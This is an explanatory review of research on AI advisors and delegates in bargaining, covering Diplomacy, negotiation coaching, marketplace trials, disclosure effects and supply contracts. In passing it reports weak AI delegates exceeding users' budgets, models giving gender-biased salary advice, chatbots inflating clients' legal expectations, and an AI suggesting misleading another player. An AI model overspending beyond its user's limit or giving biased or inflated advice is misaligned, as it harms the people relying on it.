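In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) gave people playing Diplomacy advice from CICERO, an AI that plays the game better than most people. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which players negotiate alliances, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once, so anyone can break a promise. The researchers ran 12 games with 41 human players. CICERO also played in these games and won eight.

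On every turn, each human randomly received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. A player with advice could face a player without it, so this design is better suited to studying one-sided effects than one that gives a whole group the same tool. Beginners accepted 32.6 percent of the suggested moves and 6.3 percent of the suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4 and 3.4 percent.

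Players gained the most points on turns when they received both suggested moves and suggested messages. Suggested moves alone helped a little, but suggested messages alone were associated with worse results. The effects were small. Having no advice lowered a player's gain by about a twentieth of a point per turn, or a little over one point across the 26 turns a typical participant played. Beginners probably benefited most. In five games where they received both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated, compared with the usual three or four.

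Acceptance rates understate the advice's influence, because players often put a suggested message into their own words. They also had good reasons to reject some suggestions. In one game, a player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. The AI suggested misleading Russia about the attack. The player instead asked Turkey to help defend Warsaw and kept the city. At other times, the AI recommended attacking a country that the player wanted as an ally.

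These results apply only partly to ordinary bargaining. Diplomacy has fixed rules and a way to work out strong moves, whereas the advisor for a van sale has to guess whether $10,500 is a strong offer. Suggested wording didn't help on its own, which is a bad sign for such advisors, though language models have improved a great deal since 2024.

### Learning to bargain without the assistant

Some systems try to improve the negotiator instead of the next message. *ACE* (Shea, Kallala et al., 2024) describes a system that holds practice negotiations with learners and comments on their mistakes afterward, based on what instructors look for in business school classes.

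Several of its rules are simple formulas. After the opening offer, for example, a buyer should offer less than the midpoint between their previous offer and the seller's current price, or less than their own limit if that is lower. If the van buyer has offered $9,000 and the seller wants $11,000, the midpoint is $10,000, so the system would criticize an offer of $10,200.

In the main experiment, 374 people negotiated as buyers against a GPT-4 bot, first over a used car and then over a summer sublease. Before anyone received feedback, the groups paid about the same for the car. Nobody had help while negotiating the sublease, but people who had received ACE's feedback paid $7,528 on average, about 4 percent less than the $7,827 paid by people who had received none. A third group, which received feedback that GPT-4 wrote without ACE's rules, paid $7,751, which was not a significant improvement.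 People may therefore learn less from a general chatbot's comments than from more specific ones, at least when the chatbot dates from 2024.

The sublease test came right after the feedback, so it doesn't show whether the lesson lasted. Participants also bargained with a bot until they reached an agreement, which may have made tough tactics look safer than they are. Under ACE's rule, the midpoint between the seller's opening price and the buyer's first offer should be no higher than the buyer's target. If the van seller opens at $13,500 and the buyer hopes to pay $10,000, he would have to offer at most $6,500. A private seller who would accept nothing under $8,000 might stop answering.

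### A test with real sellers

None of these studies shows how one-sided advice affects ordinary people trading their own belongings. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered an experiment that could help. The plan was for 100 participants to contact 2,000 real sellers as buyers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for used goods. For each type of product, a participant chooses four listings, and a computer randomly assigns one to each of four conditions. The buyer either bargains without AI, receives information from an AI, sends the AI's messages unchanged, or sends them after editing. In the last two conditions, the buyer also receives the AI's information.

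The comparisons would separate effects that earlier studies mixed together. Researchers can compare buyers who receive only information with buyers who also send AI messages, and can test whether human editing helps or hurts when the money is real. The main outcomes are whether the seller lowers the price and by how much, so the results will be more informative about buyers' savings than about whether sellers feel the process was fair. Sellers may also use their own chatbots. The trial was due to end in May 2026, and no results appear to be public yet.

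*PON AI Summit*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, outlines a related experiment registered by Harang Ju of MIT. Pairs of people negotiate over chat and receive suggested messages, with some prompts designed to make the suggestions warmer and others more dominant. The experiment also tests which people benefit from which style. An average could hide these differences, since firmer wording might help a shy seller but make a blunt one lose the deal.

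### When advice makes a deal impossible

Lawyers describe a different problem, which laboratory studies rarely measure. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys say that clients' use of AI has made cases harder to settle. They complain that chatbots give clients unrealistic expectations about their claims, cite inaccurate or irrelevant cases, and lead clients to second-guess their lawyers.

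*More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) reports that more people are consulting AI before they start working with a lawyer. In a 2026 survey by the legal software company Clio, 46 percent of US adults said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites the survey and explains how a client can become overconfident. A person facing a criminal charge in Kansas may find a chatbot's summary of a Tennessee ruling encouraging, even though Kansas courts may follow a different rule. A business owner may ask a chatbot about a late delivery without mentioning what she told the supplier when she heard about the delay, and learn that she can cancel the contract.

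These accounts are impressions, and nobody has counted how many settlements fail for this reason. Lawyers also see a skewed sample, because people who use a chatbot to settle a dispute on their own never come to them. Jackie Davalos and Walter Kerr, who got a $22,604 hospital bill waived after consulting Claude, might have seemed unrealistic to a lawyer at first.

In the van sale, the seller would accept as little as $8,000 and the buyer would pay up to $12,000. Suppose her advisor finds a few expensive listings and tells her that the van is worth at least $12,500 and to refuse anything less. If she believes it, the zone of possible agreement disappears and she turns down even $12,000. Her outside option hasn't changed, so she keeps a van that is worth $8,000 to her and gives up as much as $4,000. The buyer loses his share of the surplus too.

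A smaller mistake can help the seller. If the advisor puts her limit at $11,000, there is still a $1,000 range where the two sides can agree, and her sincere refusal to go lower may get her a better price than she would otherwise have asked for. This makes overconfidence hard to learn from, since a seller who gets $11,200 has no reason to think her advisor was wrong.

When both people use an AI advisor, the advisors' mistakes can add up and rule out a deal that either mistake alone would have left possible. Suppose the seller's advisor convinces her not to accept less than $10,500, and the buyer's advisor convinces him not to pay more than $9,800. Together, these mistakes move the two limits toward each other by $4,700. The limits were only $4,000 apart, so there is no longer a price both will accept.

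Lawsuits are especially vulnerable to overconfident advice, because each side decides what settlement to accept by guessing what a court would do. Suppose a plaintiff is suing for $100,000, both sides think she has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000. After costs, she can expect to gain $35,000 from a trial and the defendant can expect to lose $65,000, so any settlement between those figures is better for both. If a chatbot persuades her that her chance is 85 percent, she will demand at least $70,000, which is more than the defendant will pay, and the case goes to trial.

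In general, the bargaining zone disappears when the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate by more than the total trial costs divided by the amount at stake. Here that is $30,000 divided by $100,000, or 30 percentage points. If the defendant's own chatbot has persuaded him that she has only a 35 percent chance, the talks fail if she believes her chance is above 65 percent. The larger the claim is relative to trial costs, the less disagreement it takes to prevent a settlement.

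An advisor can encourage ambition without causing this damage if it keeps the user's target separate from their limit. The van seller can ask for $12,500 and hope to get it, while remembering that she would rather take $10,000 than keep the van. Before she refuses an offer because of her advisor's estimate, she can ask a dealer for a firm quote, so she knows what she would get if the buyer walks away.

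## How people bargain when they know the other side uses AI

Suppose the van buyer learns, before either side names a price, that the seller prepared with a chatbot. He may bargain differently even if she ignores its advice. He may offer more than he had planned because he assumes she knows what similar vans sell for and will see through a weak argument. He may tell her less about his deliveries because he wonders who wrote her friendly messages. He may also feel that she hasn't earned a gain that a machine helped her get, and refuse a price he would have accepted from an unaided seller. The first reaction raises the price, while the last lowers it or ends the talks, so the net effect is hard to predict.

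### Believing that the counterpart trained with AI

Bahmani (2026) tested these reactions in a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*. Some participants were told that their counterpart had used AI, but no counterpart had an AI advisor, so only participants' beliefs were varied.

In the first experiment, 242 business undergraduates negotiated in pairs over Zoom, and Bahmani analyzed the results of 115 people, one from each pair. One person in each pair represented a chip start-up and the other a phone manufacturer. They had to settle three issues, and each could score up to 160 points. A randomly chosen group first saw slides on what AI can do for negotiators, such as predicting the other side's concessions. They then read that, according to a friend, their counterpart had recently trained with AI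 bots and might also have live help. The control group saw neither the slides nor the friend's report.

The second experiment used the same exercise with 290 working adults, whose average age was about 41 and who could earn a bonus of up to $1.50 for a good deal. They thought they were negotiating by text with a person, but it was a ChatGPT bot that paused and made typos to seem human. Using a bot gave everyone the same kind of opponent.

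| Experiment | Participants | Average score, not told about AI | Average score, told about AI | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Women | 112.2 | 94.4 | −17.8 | 0.047 |
| First | Men | 105.2 | 108.6 | +3.4 | 0.54 |
| Second | Women | 90.6 | 83.9 | −6.7 | 0.07 |
| Second | Men | 86.8 | 93.1 | +6.3 | 0.10 |

In both experiments, hearing about the AI made no significant difference for men and women combined. But women who heard about it tended to settle for less, while men who heard about it tended to get slightly more. The gap between men's and women's reactions was small but statistically significant both times, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in scores in the first experiment and 2 to 3 percent in the second.

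Bahmani expected women to do worse because of stereotype threat, the worry of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group. Bahmani also expected men to do better because masculinity threat, the fear of losing status as a man, would make them compete harder. To measure both threats, Bahmani had participants rate how anxious, defensive, calm or confident they would feel if their names and scores became public. Neither threat explained the results, and neither did the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which Bahmani added in the second experiment. The counterpart's gender made no difference in the first experiment.

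First offers don't explain the pattern any better. In the first experiment, women who heard about the AI planned opening demands about 18 points lower than other women did. In the second, the women who heard about it had opening demands about 6 points higher, and they still ended up with less.

### How firm the gender result is

The large drop in the first experiment comes from a small sample. The standard errors imply only 16 women in each condition, and the p-value of 0.047 is just under the usual 0.05 cutoff. Significant effects in groups that small are often overestimates, and the drop was less than half as large in the bigger second experiment, where neither the women's loss nor the men's gain was significant on its own. The dissertation also gives two different p-values for the key test in the second experiment, 0.006 and 0.015, although both are below the cutoff.

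In an average of the two experiments that gives more weight to the more precise second one, women lost about 8 points out of 160, with a margin of error from about 2 to 15. Men gained about 5 points, with a margin that includes zero. So men and women probably reacted differently in this exercise, but the size of the difference is uncertain and its cause is unknown.

The slides praised AI as a negotiating tool, so the participants who saw them may have responded to that praise as much as to the news about their counterpart. By the end of the second experiment, many participants suspected they were talking to a bot (the average answer was 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7), but Bahmani found that leaving out the most suspicious participants did not change the main results. It is also unknown whether the women's counterparts gained what the women lost, because Bahmani analyzed only one person from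 each pair in the first experiment and the opponent in the second was a bot.

### When an AI makes the decisions

Bahmani's participants believed they were bargaining with a person who had used AI. In other experiments, people believed an AI was making the other side's decisions, which is closer to bargaining with a delegate.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five short games in pairs. In some cases, an early version of ChatGPT decided for one player, and both players still received whatever money the outcome gave them. People were less generous and less trusting when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. In a game where one player proposes how to split 10 units of money and the other can refuse, they offered 4.5 units instead of 4.8. In another game, 62 percent trusted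 the other side with money when ChatGPT would decide how much to return, compared with 74 percent when a person would. This caution was justified because ChatGPT tended to return little. But people also cooperated less with ChatGPT in the two games that tested cooperation, although it always cooperated. Letting people adjust ChatGPT to their own preferences did not reduce the reaction.

In the most recent study, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. In each round, a point's value started at about 25 pence and fell to zero over two minutes. Players saw each opponent labeled as human or AI, but all the players were human and nobody could see their own label.

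In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned £0.73 per round, about 18 percent less than the £0.88 earned by players labeled human. Some of the loss came from exclusion, since the "AI" players were part of 83.5 percent of final agreements and the "human" players of 88.2 percent. But about 70 percent of it came from worse terms in the agreements that included them. The loss began with the opening offers, in which players labeled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, even though players had time to learn how their opponents behaved.

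These players could see that the others were offering them less, but they had no way to tell why. Similarly, users in Anthropic's marketplace didn't notice that a weaker model was getting them worse prices.

### When a person stands behind the AI

Godazgar and colleagues found no clear evidence that people treat an AI better when they know it represents a person. They told some groups that the AI players acted independently and others that the AI players made decisions for a human. The AI label cost £0.160 per round in the first case and £0.148 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their data can't quite rule out a modest benefit from representing a person.

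In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested the same question with 78 participants at the University of Osaka. The participants, mostly students, bargained with each other or with GPT-5.4. Two players had up to three stages to divide 100 points, and the first player made the first and third offers. Each refusal cut the value of the points to 60 percent for the first player and 40 percent for the second.

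If both players cared only about money, the first player would open by offering 16 points. She could claim everything in the third stage, so in the second stage the other player would have to offer her 60 and keep 40. After one round's delay, those 40 points would be worth only 16 to him. Hardly anyone offered that little. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI.

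In a third condition, each participant had a 50 percent chance of being paid what an AI in the same role had earned against another participant, so the points that people gave up to the AI could be paid to another person. This did not make people more generous, and their average offer was 38.3, but it made them more willing to accept offers of less than half. They accepted 85.3 percent of such offers from other people, 86.0 percent from an ordinary AI and 97.6 percent from an AI whose earnings could be paid to another person.

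The AI nearly always offered 40 points, and refusing that offer was always a sacrifice because even all 100 points in the next stage would have been worth only 40 to the second player. People therefore seem to have been willing to give up points to punish a machine's unequal offer, but less willing when the punishment could hurt a person. The evidence is thin, with 18 refusals in one condition and 3 in the other and only 26 people in each, so a few stubborn participants could account for much of the difference. Participants were also told only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, and had to work out that other people's pay might too.

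Both experiments suggest that people offer less to an AI even when it earns money for a person. This matters for anyone who has an AI negotiate for them, but it's uncertain how much it applies to people who use AI only as an advisor, since they still write to the counterpart and make the decisions. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on how closely bargaining between people resembles bargaining with AI. A buyer may treat a seller as a machine if she seems to be pasting in every message from a chatbot, but may not care if she seems to have only looked up prices.

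Bahmani's second experiment comes closest to testing how people see a counterpart who is advised by AI. Participants who heard that their counterpart had used AI rated their relationship with the counterpart and the fairness of the process about the same as other participants did. A larger experiment might still find a small effect.

### Telling, denying and keeping quiet

People sometimes punish others for using AI, at least outside bargaining. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), people earned a bonus of up to £1 by counting emojis in pictures, sometimes with the option of looking up an AI's answer. Another 491 people could then spend their own money to destroy part of that bonus, with no benefit to themselves. They destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus of people who had not used the AI and 36 percent of the bonus of people who had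 used it for every picture.

Denying AI use didn't fully remove suspicion. Participants destroyed 11.5 percent of the bonus when someone reported not using the AI, compared with 9.7 percent when they could see that the person hadn't used it, a small but statistically significant difference. People who admitted using the AI for everything lost 32 percent, compared with 36 percent for those whose use was visible.

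In this experiment, the AI did the entire job and destroying a bonus cost little. A van buyer who refuses a good price to punish the seller also gives up his own gain, so he has more reason to hold back. People who regularly used language models increased their punishment less as others relied more on AI, so the penalty may shrink as more people use these models. More generally, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) finds that disclosing AI use lowers trust because it makes people question whether the work is legitimate.

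Someone with an AI advisor has a reason to keep quiet about it. When participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment did not know whether they were dealing with a person or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did toward a person, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT often. They let ChatGPT decide for them 41 percent of the time when the other side wouldn't find out, compared with 38 percent when it would.

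Suppose the van seller told the buyer about her advisor, and this cost her the same share of her gain as the AI label cost players in the group game. At a price of $10,000 she gains $2,000, so she would lose about $360 and the price would fall to about $9,640. She would then need some other reason to tell him. Her actual loss would probably be smaller, because the label in the game meant that an AI was making the decisions, not just giving advice.

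A buyer needs to know that the seller uses AI before he can respond to the risk. Once he knows, he can get his own advisor, be more careful about what he reveals, or ask the seller to back up a claim with a listing. In Rana's experiment with executives, the gap between buyers and sellers nearly disappeared when both sides had ChatGPT, so by telling him, the seller could lose most of her advantage and some goodwill.

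Yet learning that the seller uses an AI advisor could also hurt a buyer, and Bahmani's results suggest that women are particularly at risk. If a buyer assumes that the seller is better prepared and gives in sooner, disclosure meant to protect her has weakened her position. A seller could even mention an AI advisor, real or not, to intimidate buyers. A rule that requires people to disclose their advisors could therefore help some counterparts and harm others. Dvorak and colleagues warn that transparency requirements such as those in the EU's AI Act may unintentionally cause this kind of harm, and they recommend combining them with measures that build trust, such as independent testing.

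Learning that the seller uses AI may not harm the deal if it only makes the buyer more cautious. *Low Trust in Negotiations Can Lead to High Gains* (Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes an experiment without AI in which 160 MBA students played recruiters and job candidates. Pairs with low trust had joint gains up to 15 percent higher than other pairs, probably because they asked harder questions and assumed less. A wary van buyer might ask when the seller can hand over the van and find out that Friday delivery is easy for her.

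How the seller tells him may matter too. Bahmani suggests presenting AI as a tool for mutual benefit. For example, she could say that she used a chatbot to look up the prices of similar vans, and send him the list. He would then know what the chatbot did and have the same prices, so he wouldn't have to guess how much of an advantage it gave her. None of these experiments tested whether such an explanation makes people less resentful or intimidated.

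## Who gets the better advisor

A buyer who learns that the seller has an AI advisor can get one too. In Rana's experiment with executives, the gap between buyers and sellers nearly closed when both sides had ChatGPT, but everyone used the same tool after the same training. Outside the experiment, a seller may pay for a chatbot's best model while the buyer uses a free one, and a van dealer may own a system that has learned from thousands of the dealer's past sales.

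People disagree about whether AI advisors will make bargaining more equal. Some predict they will, because cheap advice will do the most for those who never had an agent or a lawyer. Others predict that the best tools, and the skill to use them, will go to people and companies that already have strong bargaining positions.

### Cheap expertise

Most people buy a home about once a decade, while the professionals they negotiate with do deals every day. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI can draw on the experience of millions of transactions to give every user the bargaining power of someone who trades often.

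Experience seems to help negotiators. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which experienced traders captured more of the surplus and patient buyers got lower prices. They also cite a program, trained on eBay transactions, that did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. An advisor can recommend both tactics to a first-time buyer, though the buyer still has to spend the extra time bargaining.

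Suppose the van seller is a dealer who would take $2,600 of the $4,000 surplus from an inexperienced buyer. If an advisor lets anyone bargain as well as a dealer, the buyer's gain rises from $1,400 to $2,000, and the dealer gains nothing from using it himself. The Diplomacy experiment with CICERO fits this pattern, since beginners probably benefited most from its advice. But if the dealer has an advisor that bargains better than either person, he gets the larger share again, and the split then depends more on the quality of the two advisors than on the experience of the two people.

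Some of the benefit of an AI advisor also disappears once everyone has one. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic help with application essays raises job seekers' chances of being hired. But they add that when anyone can produce a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, employers receive more applications and find it harder to pick the right person.

### What a better advisor costs

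Shahidi and colleagues suggest that AI agents could be cheaper than human ones because software costs almost nothing to copy. But if an agent does better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes of the negotiation. Providers might offer a limited free version alongside a premium plan.

If $200 of extra computing would get a seller a 1 percent higher price, it would be worth buying for a $500,000 house, where it would bring in $5,000, but not for a $10,000 van, where it would bring in $100. Within a single deal, the buyer and the seller are dividing the same surplus, so each has as much reason to pay as the other. The imbalance arises when one side makes many deals. A dealer who sells 500 vans a year can recover the cost of a $20,000 system if each van sells for $40 more, while a private buyer would have to save the whole $20,000 on one van.

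Private buyers can share the cost if a company sells the same advisor to thousands of them, and general chatbots already work this way. The second prediction therefore depends mostly on things a general chatbot can't supply, such as the dealer's own sales records.

People who don't want to pay for their own assistant may use the one the marketplace provides. Shahidi and colleagues call this a "bowling-shoe" agent, as opposed to one that users bring themselves. A bowling-shoe agent can use the platform's private data, but it may steer the user toward what suits the platform.

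### Two models in one marketplace

The best evidence that a stronger model gets real people better deals comes from Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 with 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee about what they would buy and sell and at what prices, and Anthropic gave each person's AI delegate $100 to spend. The delegates then listed items, haggled and closed deals over Slack without consulting anyone.

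Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and afterward people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't know which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey.

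In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market made only about five. Anthropic estimated the effect on prices by comparing the same items across the four markets. Sellers with Opus got $2.68 more for an item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each effect was 12 to 13 percent of the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bike, with the same owner and the same buyer, sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

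The average price was $24.18 when a seller with Opus met a buyer with Haiku, and $18.63 when both had Opus. This $5.55 gap is larger than the $2.45 effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two groups also differed in what they were trading. The $2.45 figure holds the item constant, so it is the better estimate of how much more a buyer pays with a weak model.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 meant balanced. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. An average near 4 could hide deals that seemed unfair in opposite directions, but the other answers also showed little sign that people noticed a difference. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a 7-point scale, which could easily be chance.

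Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. They saw both sets of results, and 17 preferred the Opus results while 11 preferred the Haiku results. Preferring the Haiku results isn't necessarily a mistake, because the two sets contained different things and someone may care more about getting the right bike than about paying $10 less. In ordinary life, people see only one set of results, so a disadvantage would be even harder to spot.

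The participants were volunteers trading with coworkers, and half of the items sold for $12 or less. People would probably check the price more carefully when buying something expensive, such as a van.

### With a person in between

Opus and Haiku were delegates in this trial. If Haiku had been an advisor instead, the bike's owner would have seen the $38 offer before it became a deal and could have looked up what broken bikes sell for.

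*Choose Your Agent* allows a rough guess at how much the gap would narrow if the AI advised a person instead of negotiating directly. When players had an advisor, about 39 percent of their offers came straight from the AI. If a better model helped only through those offers, the $2.68 advantage would shrink to about $1.05. The true figure could be higher, because people also use parts of suggestions they edit, and a suggested price can influence the next offer they write alone.

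Catching bad advice also takes some knowledge of the market. Someone who has sold ten bikes will question a suggestion of $38, while someone who has never sold one may send it. So human judgment may do little to protect inexperienced negotiators, who have the most to gain from good advice.

People know their own tastes better than any delegate does. Anthropic's follow-up study, *Project Swap* (September 2026), measured this gap. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and sent a delegate to trade for them. Each person also ranked ten books, and the delegate's ranking agreed with theirs on 61 percent of pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is not far above chance. The market fell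 short mostly because the delegates knew too little about their users, not because they traded badly. Someone using an advisor can make up for this by turning down a book she knows she won't read.

Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and different instructions, and the model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is consistent with the earlier Project Deal results, in which buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more on average than other buyers, a difference indistinguishable from no effect. If this holds generally, access to a strong model matters more than skill in using one.

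### Skill at giving instructions

Imas, Lee and Misra (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked people to write instructions for AI delegates that would haggle over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving a surplus of $4,000, as with the van. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus was a thousandth of the average surplus their two delegates won, or $2 for someone whose delegates always got an even split. Everyone therefore had the same goal, so differences in taste should not have affected the results.

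The results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same sale themselves. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the delegates had no information about who had written their instructions. Switching to better models made little difference.

*Agentic Interactions* uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI so that it pursues what its user wants, and warns that it could become a new source of inequality. However, some of the demographic patterns were the reverse of those seen when people negotiate with each other. Someone who haggles badly in person may write good instructions, so AI may change who has the advantage as well as enlarge existing advantages.

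These results probably conflict with Anthropic's partly because the Camry participants wrote their own instructions. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed people and Anthropic turned their answers into instructions, which probably evened out differences in how well people explain themselves. Comparing aggressive instructions with others may also have been the wrong test. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents got better results in MIT's international AI negotiation competition.

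The Camry experiment used delegates, but an advisor also depends on what its user says. A van seller who mentions the dealer's quote and that nobody else has called gives her advisor far more useful information than one who types "how much should I ask?" Unlimited testing did not remove the differences in the Camry experiment, so practice alone may not close this gap. An advisor that asks about limits, alternatives and deadlines, as Claude did in its interviews, might help less fluent users more than fluent ones.

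### Weak models against strong ones

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. Both models in a negotiation knew the retail price, but only the seller's model knew the wholesale cost. To measure what a weak model costs its user, they started with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, then replaced one side's model with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models.

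Buyers with a weak model paid 1 to 2 percent more. Sellers with a weak model got 9.5 percent less on average, and 14 percent less with GPT-3.5. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the sellers' figure as lost profit, but it is the fall in the sale price. The percentage loss of profit would be larger, because a seller's costs don't fall with the price. If a van would otherwise sell for $10,000, with the buyer and seller each gaining $2,000, a 9.5 percent lower price cuts the seller's gain to $1,050, and a 2 percent higher price cuts the buyer's gain to $1,800.

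Buyers lost less than sellers partly because of the retail price. When both sides had DeepSeek-R1, the discount averaged only about 6 percent, so a buyer with a poor delegate could not do much worse without paying more than the list price. A posted price can protect a badly advised buyer, but a seller has no similar protection if her delegate keeps conceding. The averages mostly reflect houses, since the average payment was about $1.4 million. GPT-3.5 is also much weaker than the free chatbots people use now, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's gaps, though larger Qwen models also did better than smaller ones.

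Buyers' delegates also got smaller discounts when their budgets were larger, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. The delegates tended to accept any price below the budget instead of pushing for a better one. A van buyer who tells his advisor that he could pay $12,000 may likewise get less ambitious suggestions than one who says $10,500. Weak models exceeded their users' budgets more often, especially when the budget was low. The smallest Qwen model in the main experiment did so in 11.8 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7 percent. An advisor can't overspend like this because the user has to agree to the price. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that people aren't ready to delegate such decisions and should "maybe just use it as an information search tool".

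On December 5, 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* reported that Yale was promoting a study testing which of five leading models wins when two of them bargain. The announcement did not name the study or the models, but its figures match a tournament by Bergemann and colleagues at Yale, in which one model both won the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals.

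In that tournament, strong models did about equally well on cheap and expensive items, while weaker ones did well only where the gap between the two sides' limits was wide enough to leave room for mistakes, mainly on expensive items. If the same is true of advisors, people with weak ones would lose the largest share of the surplus on cheap goods. People with little money buy more of these goods and are also more likely to use a free chatbot.

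### Different advice from the same model

The same chatbot can give two people unequal advice. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked language models what starting salary an applicant should request, varying details such as the applicant's gender. In one example, OpenAI's o3 suggested that an experienced medical specialist in Denver ask for $400,000 if male and $280,000 if female.

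Employers rarely pay more than a candidate requests, so an advisor that suggests a low number can limit the candidate's salary. Suppose a hospital would pay up to $380,000, opens at $260,000 and settles halfway between that offer and each candidate's request. A man advised to request $400,000 gets $330,000, and a woman advised to request $280,000 gets $270,000. She may be pleased to have gotten $10,000 more than the first offer, and she couldn't learn from the conversation that a man had received different advice.

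The Denver example is more extreme than the typical result. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, put 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT. Changing the candidate's gender made a statistically significant difference in all four, but changing the university or major mattered more. The largest gaps were between versions of ChatGPT, and between prompts written as the employee and as the employer. Two candidates with identical backgrounds could therefore get quite different salary targets because one of them used an older version.

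Bias can also hurt the person on the other side of the negotiation. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked models for advice involving a named person, such as what to offer for that person's car. The advice tended to disadvantage people whose names are common among women and racial minorities, and it was worst for people with names associated with Black women. An advisor with this bias saves the buyer money, and the seller sees only a low offer. Including a relevant number in the prompt counteracted the bias, but adding descriptive details did not reliably do so. A woman who gives her advisor the posted salary range will therefore probably get advice closer to a man's, though people often ask a chatbot because they don't have such a figure.

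All three tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps in current chatbots may be smaller or larger. Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that a chatbot with memory of past conversations may already have its user's gender stored, so these differences could arise even when the user leaves it out of the question.

### Companies that negotiate with thousands of suppliers

The widest gaps may be between organizations and the people or small firms they deal with. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. These agents act for the buyer, and the supplier may be a person with a chatbot or no help.

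Some small suppliers gain even when only the buyer has an AI. A company with thousands of suppliers can't assign an employee to bargain with each one, so the smaller ones often have to accept standard terms. Walmart's chatbot, for example, offered Canadian suppliers concessions on contract termination in return for better payment schedules for Walmart. A supplier that values a secure contract more than quick payment is better off with that trade.

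A large company that buys from many small suppliers has far more reason than any one of them to invest in a good AI negotiation system. Suppose it buys $50,000 of goods a year from each of 2,000 suppliers, and a better system would save it 1.5 percent, as Walmart's pilot did. The company gains $1.5 million a year, and each supplier loses at most $750. The company could spend $1 million on the system, while no supplier would spend more than $750. The suppliers together have as much at stake as the company, so a trade association or an AI firm could profitably build one advisor for all of them, but someone would have to organize it.

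The company also learns faster. It can ask 1,000 suppliers for a 2 percent discount and another 1,000 for 3 percent, then estimate the acceptance rate for each request to within about 3 percentage points. An advisor in a private sale has to guess these rates. Each supplier sees only one request and cannot tell that it was part of a test.

The company's delegate also has an advantage in patience. Shahidi and colleagues note that an AI agent is limited mainly by computing power, not time, so it can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep each going longer. A supplier's owner with an advisor still has to read every message. In Rubinstein's model, the side with a slightly lower cost per round can win the entire surplus. A real company wouldn't get everything, but its owner-operated supplier has good reason to settle early.

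This advantage depends on the quality of the company's software. In Liang and Xu's simulated supply chains, the class of model had a statistically significant effect on how often and how quickly the agents agreed. They took about three rounds on average, while fully rational agents would have needed 1.25. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) also found substantial gaps between models across more than 110 tasks, some of which had one buyer bargaining with several competing sellers. Stanford HAI warns that suppliers without ample resources could lose millions as the largest companies automate their negotiations. It is extrapolating from simulated consumer sales, and no one has yet measured what such systems cost real suppliers.

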